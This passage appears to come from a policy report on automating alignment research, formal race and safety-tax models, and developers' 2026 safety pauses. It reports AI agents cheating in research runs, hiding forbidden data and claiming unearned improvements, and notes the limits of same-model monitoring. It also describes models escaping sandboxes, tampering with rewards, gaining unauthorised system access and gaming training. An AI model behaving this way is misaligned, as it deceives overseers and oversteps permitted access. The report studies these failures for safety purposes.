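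**Checking results.** Capability research is easier to check than alignment research. A developer can train a model, test it and change the training, often within days. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, point out that the most important alignment result cannot be tested this way, because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal.

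Safety research may need less compute than capabilities research. The August study used about 75 hours of chip time for each behaviour (about 150 half-hour attempts), a fortieth of what Owen and Bye gave each agent. The less research depends on compute, the more extra AI labour speeds it up. In Greenblatt's formula, where labour's exponent is 0.55, quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.8, progress would be three times as fast. Safety research loses some of this advantage if researchers have to repeat their experiments on frontier models, and the failure to transfer to Sonnet 4 suggests they do.

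Capability and safety research both depend on judgment. Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust in AI research generally. Bad judgment usually wastes a capability team's time and computing power, but the team is warned when its next model disappoints. A safety team may get no such warning before the model is in use.

The difference in how easily capability and safety research can be checked could outweigh everything else. Suppose AI makes easily checked work ten times as fast and leaves other work unchanged, and that easily checked work makes up 70% of capability research but only 40% of safety research. Capability research then takes 37% as long as before, and safety research 64%. The hypothetical developer would have about 0.62 years for safety work that takes 0.90. It would fall more than three months behind with each generation,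 compared with almost two months without AI, even though its safety research would be faster. These shares are illustrative, and if they were equal, the developer would keep up.

### When the researcher may be unsafe

An AI system with bad goals could sabotage the alignment research it does. It could hide evidence against its successor or recommend training that leaves the successor with the same goals. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and argue that the plan to have AI do this research could fail even without it.

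In one scenario, each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is secretly pursuing its own goals. If one assessment is overconfident, an unsafe model could end up helping to assess its successor. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's research mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Later research may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

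The agents share weights and training data, so their errors are also likely to be correlated. Suppose a safety assessment uses five studies, each with a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, all five studies will be misleading in 1 in 100,000 cases. If half of each study's risk comes from an assumption they all share, all five will be misleading in about 5% of cases, or 5,000 times as often. Commissioning 50 more studies from the same agents would hardly reduce that 5%.

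Supporters of automated research answer that developers can begin with narrow tasks and check the results separately. Chen and colleagues chose well-defined failures partly so that they could judge each method using benchmarks fixed in advance. They used the operating system to prevent the agents from accessing the hidden benchmark. The agents had to describe each method before they saw its results, and a monitor read the code before it ran.

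These precautions were necessary because some agents cheated. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden data. In the April experiment, an agent that was supposed to predict whether code was correct ran the code to get the answer. The capability agents behaved similarly. Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", in its own words, and then claimed an improvement.

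The 2.4% is a minimum because it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so it may have the same blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but accepts that this may not be true of future models. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents are not good enough at finding where research has exploited its scoring. A monitor from another developer, with people inspecting a sample of the runs, would be a more independent check.

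Narrow tasks make the plan safer because they leave the hardest judgments to people, such as whether ten benchmarks cover the failures that matter and whether the evidence justifies releasing a model. Those judgments need senior researchers, whom the field is short of, so automation may ease the shortage of people who run experiments but worsen the shortage of people who can judge them. Anthropic expects that evaluating research could replace producing ideas as the main bottleneck.

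Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to hand more of the judgment to AI agents. Developers could train agents on research that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, or they could split a difficult judgment into parts that people can assess. Neither approach yet solves the problem of combining pieces of evidence that share errors. Better weak-to-strong supervision might help, and Anthropic had its agents work on that problem partly because researchers could later use the methods to train agents to evaluate less clear-cut work.

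### Measuring a real gain in safety

More papers or more code would be poor evidence that AI is making models safer, because AI makes both easier to produce whether or not they are useful. Extra research can even do harm if it makes a safety assessment too large for anyone to check.

A controlled trial would be more informative. Researchers could train a set of models, give some of them hidden bad goals, and ask safety teams with and without AI agents to find the affected models in a fixed time. The trial would have to be fairly large. If unaided teams found 50% of the hidden goals and aided teams found 80%, each group would need to examine about 40 affected models to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a clear result would apply only to the kinds of bad goal the researchers had thought to plant.

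The important test of a new training method is whether it still works on the next frontier model after all that model's other training, as measured by outsiders using tests the agents have never seen. A developer could also provide direct evidence of a lower time-to-deployment tax by showing that its safety work takes less time while independent evaluators find no increase in serious problems.

Researchers could also test AI on past failures. Anthropic went back over the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website and found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of them. For alignment, researchers could collect failures discovered only after a model's release, give agents the information available before it, and count both the failures the agents find and the false alarms they raise. The agents must not have seen accounts of the failures during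 training. Owen and Bye ran into this problem when they found that newer models had memorised details of the discovery they were supposed to make.

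## Mathematical models of racing and of paying for safety

Faster safety research helps only if developers wait for its results. The earlier examples treated the length of this delay as fixed, but developers choose it, and their choice depends on what their rivals do. Researchers study such choices with formal models. They specify what each developer wants and can do, then work out what it would do if it expected its rivals to pursue their own interests too. These models can show which assumptions are enough to make a rational developer neglect safety, but they cannot measure how dangerous AI is.

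### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

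A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is low, a team can easily make up for a lack of skill by taking risks. For example, when µ is 1, the weakest possible team could tie with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest took all of them.

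If two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same s in equilibrium and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which here equals s, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its AI is 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5. A team therefore gains by cutting safety whenever s is above 0.5, and both teams end up at 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with no chance of disaster.

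With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ ÷ (e × n), with a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster these formulas imply when µ is 1.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
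| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In this case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

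Knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk because close competitors can see how close they are. If the leading team is ahead by a margin m and chooses a safety level s, its rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − m. Winning that way is worth about s − m to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), so the rival has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most m ÷ e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without giving its rival a reason to overtake.

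This result about information depends heavily on the model's details. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which making capabilities public usually reduces the risk. The exception is a fiercely competitive race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory. In the 2013 model, each team also chooses its safety level only once. A team can learn how strong its rival is, but it cannot slow down in response to seeing its rival do so.

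Teams in this model neglect safety only if precautions slow them down and they care who finishes first. They need not be reckless or misjudge the danger. Weaker rivalry can produce restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competing states and finds that when hostility is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

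People who fall behind also seem to take more risks, at least in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate rewards, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices reflected their attitude to risk, their opponent's behaviour, their own early choices and a fear of falling behind. Participants risked only their own outcomes, so the experiment did not test whether people would endanger everyone else to win.

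### Whether a lower tax means a lower risk

Reducing how much precautions slow development may not make AI safer, because a developer can use a safety improvement either to build the same system with less risk or to build a more capable system with the same risk as before. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this choice. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, competition can lead developers to take so much extra risk that a safety breakthrough brings no benefit. Economists call this response risk compensation. It also happens with seat belts and bicycle helmets, but it usually cancels only part of their benefit.

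The model of Jensen and colleagues shows how much of the benefit might disappear. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety odds = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety odds of 4 mean a developer avoids causing a disaster four times out of five. The number θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a high alignment tax. θ can be negative, as when customers refuse to buy a self-driving car that isn't safe. Each developer's chance of winning the prize is its share of total performance, but nobody wins if any developer causes a disaster.

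Take two identical developers with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1 and B = 1, who lose only the prize if there is a disaster. Performance is then the square root of performance compute, so

safety odds = A × √(safety compute ÷ performance compute)

Each developer divides its compute so that the last unit is worth the same in either use. This condition works out as

safety compute ÷ performance compute = 2 ÷ (safety odds − 1)

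Together, the two equations give

(safety odds)² × (safety odds − 1) = 2A²

If A² is 24, the safety odds are 4, because 16 × 3 = 48. Each developer then has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster. The chance that both do is 64%, which leaves a total risk of 36%.

If a breakthrough doubles A, the same safety compute achieves twice as much. Each developer responds by cutting its safety compute by about 19% and raising its performance compute by about 38%. Their safety odds settle at 6.1 and the total risk at 26%. If they had kept their compute unchanged, the odds would have risen to 8 and the risk would have fallen to 21%, so they trade about a third of the possible safety gain for speed. When θ is 2, the same breakthrough lowers the risk only from 36% to 32%.

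Reducing the compute needed for safety therefore still lowers the total risk in these two cases, though by less than one might expect. If safety compute stayed the same, doubling A would increase the risk only if performance rose by more than a factor of 2^(1/θ), or by more than 41% when θ is 2. Trager and colleagues' model does allow the risk to increase, but Modeling Cooperation notes that this requires the breakthrough to work at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins, and considers it highly unlikely in practice.

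A fall in the price of compute is more likely to backfire, because it makes performance cheaper as well as safety. If developers buy c times as much compute for each purpose, the extra safety compute multiplies the odds of safety by c^α and the extra performance divides them by c^(βθ). The odds of safety therefore fall if θ > α ÷ β. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines the outcome when identical developers can change how they divide their compute. The table repeats the example for a 75% cut in the price of compute, starting each time from a risk of 36%.

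| θ | Total risk before the price cut | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 36% | 39% |

Compute per safety researcher may be growing quickly, but this does not guarantee safer models, because developers also use the extra compute to improve performance. The risk can rise if more capable systems are much harder to make safe. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of parameter values and checked that each claim held, but they did not prove their claims in general. They also assumed that the prize is the same however capable the winning system is, whereas a real developer earns more from a better model.

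Risk compensation should be weakest among developers that already build the most capable system they can. A safety improvement makes them safer because they cannot easily turn it into more performance, whereas a cautious developer that has been holding back has more room to speed up. Safety research might therefore do the most good at the least careful companies, provided they adopt it. Techniques that also make models more capable, as learning from human feedback did, are an exception because they raise the limit on performance.

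Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. But a modest subsidy to a somewhat more cautious developer can raise the risk, because its rival spends less on safety to keep up. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than changing prices unconditionally.

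### Gan's model of how to divide compute

A regulator could also directly require developers to use more compute for safety, but this would leave less for other uses. Gan models a single developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the best human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

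The developer is assumed to start with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Safety's 5% is about 9% of research compute, compared with Anthropic's estimate of 6% for one week in July. Total compute doubles every six months, so the amount in a constant share doubles too.

**Capability growth.** Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

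monthly growth in F = φ(F) × √(research share × total compute)

φ(F) is how much the current model helps with research, and it increases tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows progress by 29% at a given capability and date. The developer would finish after 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of only 4.1 months, because total compute keeps growing.

**Safety knowledge.** Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, Z, that reduces all later risk:

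monthly growth in Z = 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)]

Adding 0.69 to Z takes about eight months at the starting share and halves the risk from then on. Half of that learning comes from studying models the developer has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. Doubling the safety share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

**Risk.** The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment, the monthly risk is

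[h(F) + k(F) × monthly growth in F] × e^(−Z)

The term h(F) is a risk per month, since a model in use has repeated chances to cause harm. The term k(F) is a risk per step of capability, since training a stronger model is dangerous however long it takes. For example, if a step carries a 2% risk of its own and another 2% for each month it takes, the total risk is about 4% if the step takes one month and about 6% if it takes two. Slowing down can still reduce the total risk, because the developer knows more about safety when it reaches the more dangerous levels.

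In Gan's main scenario, the total risk at full speed is 75%, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability. In the model, the developer reaches the halfway point only after about 15 months, so most of the danger falls in the last three months. Safety knowledge gained in the first year protects against nearly all of the danger.

The regulator tries to minimise the total risk within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The second limit is a crude way to account for a rival that would overtake the developer if the delay were longer.

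### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Extra compute for safety can come from customers, which leaves the pace of progress unchanged, or from capability research, which slows progress and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In Gan's main comparison, moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety removes 25% more risk than moving one from customers. But it also delays the end of the period by 0.11 months and makes customers wait longer for better models.

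How much service customers lose because of that wait depends on how much of capability research's compute they can use once the period ends and research no longer needs it. If they can use all of it, their share of compute jumps from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot of service with each month of delay. Taking compute for safety from research then removes about a quarter less risk per unit of lost service than taking it from customers, so it should come from customers. If customers can use no more than their original 45%, they lose less from delay. Taking the compute from research then removes about a third more risk per unit of lost service, so capability research should contribute too. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5% of the compute.

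As the regulator accepts larger losses for customers, the case for taking safety compute from capability research grows stronger, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Once the regulator is willing to let customers lose more than about 30% of their services, the next unit of safety compute should come from research, even if customers could use all the compute that research later frees. The same is true at the smaller limit of 11.5% if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute. Anthropic may be in that position, based on a figure of 73% from its 2026 accounts, but that figure also includes free users and the company's own use of its models.

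With the 11.5% limit, the regulator could move enough compute from customers to safety to hold safety's share at 14.8% throughout, which would cut the risk from 75% to 58%. A better plan gives safety over a third of the compute at first, then lowers that share in stages, back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This would reduce the risk to 51% with no delay, and customers would lose no more than under the first plan. It works better because early safety research protects against more of the danger, and customers lose less early on, when models are weaker and compute is scarcer.

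If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14%. These are scenario results, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used 25% as a lower case. Gan then chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%. In both cases the plan roughly halves the risk summed over the whole period, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the 75% case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the 25% case. (A summed risk H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 1.39 corresponds to 75%.) The halving follows largely from the assumption that safety research works well, so it is not evidence for that assumption.

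Other assumptions matter just as much. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from capability research would reduce risk less than taking it from customers, because the harm from extra months of exposure would outweigh the benefit of extra knowledge. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts, perhaps because a system still under control helps to align its successors. In one test where the danger continued, giving safety a constant share of compute taken from customers, with the same 11.5% limit, left the chance of catastrophe at 99.25%.

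### What other models hold fixed

In Gan's model, no rivals react to the developer, and the developer does not choose its own safety budget. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper on competing labs, treats research shares as fixed and separates three obstacles to slowing down: impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. In other economists' models, competing companies make their own choices, and the conclusions depend partly on what the companies cannot change.

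In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that each have fixed resources and decide once how to divide them between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total is split among more companies, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

When enough companies are racing to build AGI, each keeps going even though it would be better off if nobody built it. For example, three companies might compete for a prize worth 10, with a 60% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 10 whether or not it took part. Each expects 0.4 × 10 ÷ 3 − 0.6 × 10, or about −4.7, from racing. A company that quits while the others continue expects −6, assuming the chance of catastrophe stays the same, so each stays in the race. If all three quit, each gets 0. *Strategic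 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument, that the loss from a shared catastrophe cancels out when each competitor compares moving first with waiting.

This helps to explain how a company's leaders can sincerely ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* adds that a company may benefit from a believable commitment to go slower, because its rivals should then slow down too. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies, they can also make it safer, because each company has enough to spend on both speed and safety.

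*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can either speed up or delay the release of an AI system. A company may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or it may wait, letting its rivals run the experiments and learning from the results.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that control how fast they develop AI but not how fast safety improves. Each company picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk while both companies' capabilities are at or below the threshold. If either company's capability exceeds it, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can strike at any time. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a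 smaller rate β.

In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time has the same value, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Two limits then decide what happens:

- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), both companies earn more by racing together than by keeping pace with safety, so they cannot sustain pacing.
- If λ is above (1 − g) × α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.
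- Between the limits, each company will pace if it expects the other to do so, and race if it expects the other to race.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so a risk of 0.7 could lead to either outcome. If safety progress speeds up to g = 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the same risk rules out constant racing. Better safety research makes restraint more attractive in this model because companies give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers instead use part of the improvement to go faster. The two results are more compatible than they seem, since companies that keep pace with faster safety progress also advance faster, but without exceeding the threshold.

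Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Companies that also cared about harm to everyone else would find it easier to slow down. Secrecy makes this harder, because a company that can keep a new model private for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar conclusion about secrecy in an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a company that stops can never restart. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may race for ever, and a disaster is then certain. When trust is very low, this is the only possible outcome, because each company thinks its rival may be of a kind that never stops. Developers in these models therefore benefit from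 seeing what their rivals do, although Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing how strong their rivals are could make them less careful.

The economist Charles Jones asked in a 2025 paper how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Gan places the paper among growth models that weigh safety against consumption, in which safety mainly reduces what people can consume. The speed of AI development is not the main choice in these models, though Jones had considered when AI progress should stop in an earlier paper. In an older growth model by Jones, society puts more of its research into saving lives as it grows richer, because extra consumption becomes less valuable. The regulator in Gan's model instead spends most heavily on safety at the start, partly because the danger ends when the period does and partly because the limit on lost services counts early and late services equally.

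Jones ends a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for AI, should fund safety research. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the resulting rise in the price of compute would by itself make identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. The research funded by the tax could reduce the risk even if θ were lower, as long as developers did not use too much of the improvement to move faster.

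## What developers have done under competition

Unlike developers in the formal models, real companies don't know the odds of disaster or the value of winning. They describe their decisions publicly only when they want to or when an accident leaves them little choice. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave unusually full accounts of several decisions in which safety and speed conflicted.

### Anthropic loosens a promise

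Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly promised that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Each capability level had its own safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put a level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level.

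In the earlier inequality, this promise set D, the accepted delay, to however long the safety work took. Anthropic (2026) reports that it introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that the policy led it to develop better classifiers. The higher levels looked much harder to meet. Anthropic had left them largely undefined but expected them to include protection against attackers with the resources of a government. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible". A company that had promised to wait for such protection might have to stop indefinitely while its rivals carried on.

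On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that structure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now calls many of its plans public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress on them. In exchange, it agreed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

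Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety and had come to favour competitiveness and growth. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone.

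The third reason is the most persuasive, since promising to do the impossible amounts to promising to stop. The uncertainty about thresholds could equally justify more caution, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The change also gave up a commitment to go slower that rivals could believe, which is valuable in a race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. Some may have made the policy stricter, but changing it about once a month makes it hard for rivals to rely on.

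### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI also had a written policy, its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, and by August early evidence suggested that its coming Astra model might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, described a halt to some "internal activities" on 10 August.

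OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed a broader slowdown eight days later. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run indefinitely while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Immediately after the breach, it had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems.

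OpenAI wrote that these measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. If a developer monitors work that uses 30% of its compute, monitoring takes another 6% of its compute. Anthropic's first classifiers had a similar overhead of 23.7% before a redesign cut it to about 1%, so OpenAI may also be able to reduce its overhead. Many Astra workloads were still on hold when OpenAI published these details, though the loss to research may have been smaller if other models could do some of the work.

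Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks that summer. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three outside tests, and Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a fourth, run by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company stopped higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and built a classifier to detect escapes. It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, which held back safety work because nobody could learn from those tests until they resumed.

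Both companies faced competitive pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that both were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. They seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems and other senior safety staff had recently left. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner still thought the pause was a good sign. In her view, pacing means giving developers as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard.

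These pauses show that leading developers will accept a delay of several weeks after a frightening accident. They are weaker evidence about whether a developer would wait that long because of a risk that had not yet caused an accident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### When checks fall behind

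Developers rarely announce that they have shortened a test. The clearest sign is that some outside testers now get access for less time. Anthropic has documented in detail a related case in which it formally followed its testing procedure, but training moved faster than the testing.

Anthropic had an automated system to review every reinforcement-learning environment before and during training, because a flawed environment can reward a model for cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than the system could vet them. People had to judge each environment the system flagged, and flaws accumulated faster than staff could fix them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought. It tries to avoid this because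 such training may teach a model to hide its reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Most teams returned by early summer. If the engineers spent two to three months on this work, the company gave up 25 to 38 person-years of product development.

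Even this did not remove all the flaws, and Anthropic suspects the remaining ones contributed to the incidents in the summer. To see what flawed environments could do, it trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the suspicion but does not prove it, because cheating was far more concentrated in this model's training than in a normal model's.

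Anthropic lost the least time when it caught a problem early. In February, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, and went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier. The later repair took a month. Pre-release testing was a poor substitute for catching problems early. In its assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had already acknowledged errors in how it trained, monitored and evaluated Mythos Preview, and had concluded that the same rigour would be inadequate for more capable models.

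### Holding back a model

A developer can also limit who gets a model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations and gave the public Claude Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards. Quartz reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers attacked the models for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request. Anthropic still accepted that the safeguards would make Fable 5 perform worse in areas such as cybersecurity.

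In June 2026, days after the launch, a government export-control order made Anthropic suspend access. Anthropic objected that the same standard, applied to every company, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair legal process grounded in technical facts. Customers were using Fable 5 again by the end of August. A company can sincerely support regulation and still resist a particular restriction, but the episode suggests that companies prefer to control the size of the alignment tax themselves.

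Restricting a release also doesn't set back the developer's own research if its staff keep using the model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic intended only for internal use. Anthropic could still use that model to help build the next one, even though customers never got it.

### The cases outsiders never see

Public cases are a biased sample of what developers do. A company has good reasons to announce a costly pause, especially before it sells shares, and few reasons to announce that it skipped a test and nothing went wrong. Suppose developers make ten pauses and take ten shortcuts, and the public learns of eight pauses but only two shortcuts. Someone who counted the known cases would conclude that developers choose safety 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

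Some of the bias runs the other way, because accidents attract attention and staff who leave in protest tell reporters what went wrong, while a team that takes an extra week over a test makes no news. Most of the cases also come from two companies. Much less is known about what Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI gave up for safety, although Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system during a test. So while the cases are good evidence of what a developer can do when it wants to, they don't reliably show how often developers do it.

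### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that society may need more time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

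Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures a day later. Fortune (2026) later gave a figure of more than 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jan Leike, whose three taxes began this discussion. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. An early tally divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

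| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Support among researchers was probably higher, since these totals cover all staff. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent.

These companies gave up very little by signing, since the letter didn't bind them to anything. Still, their support is consistent with the formal result that companies may keep racing even when all of them would prefer a general slowdown. Nate Soares, who had written about serial research, thought the letter understated the danger. He compared the signatories to engineers who say that a bridge could greatly improve commuting while experts disagree about whether it will collapse. Mowshowitz shared some of these complaints but defended the wording because it attracted so many signatures.

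### Amodei's September essay

Six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, though progress "will still seem fast". He was persuaded because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together with what he saw as fanatical devotion. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

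Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act for long on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later systems. He compared this to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, models misbehaved in ways researchers could study, so extra time had become more useful. This is a reason to expect safety research to become more productive as models become more capable, at least until they become too good at hiding their behaviour.

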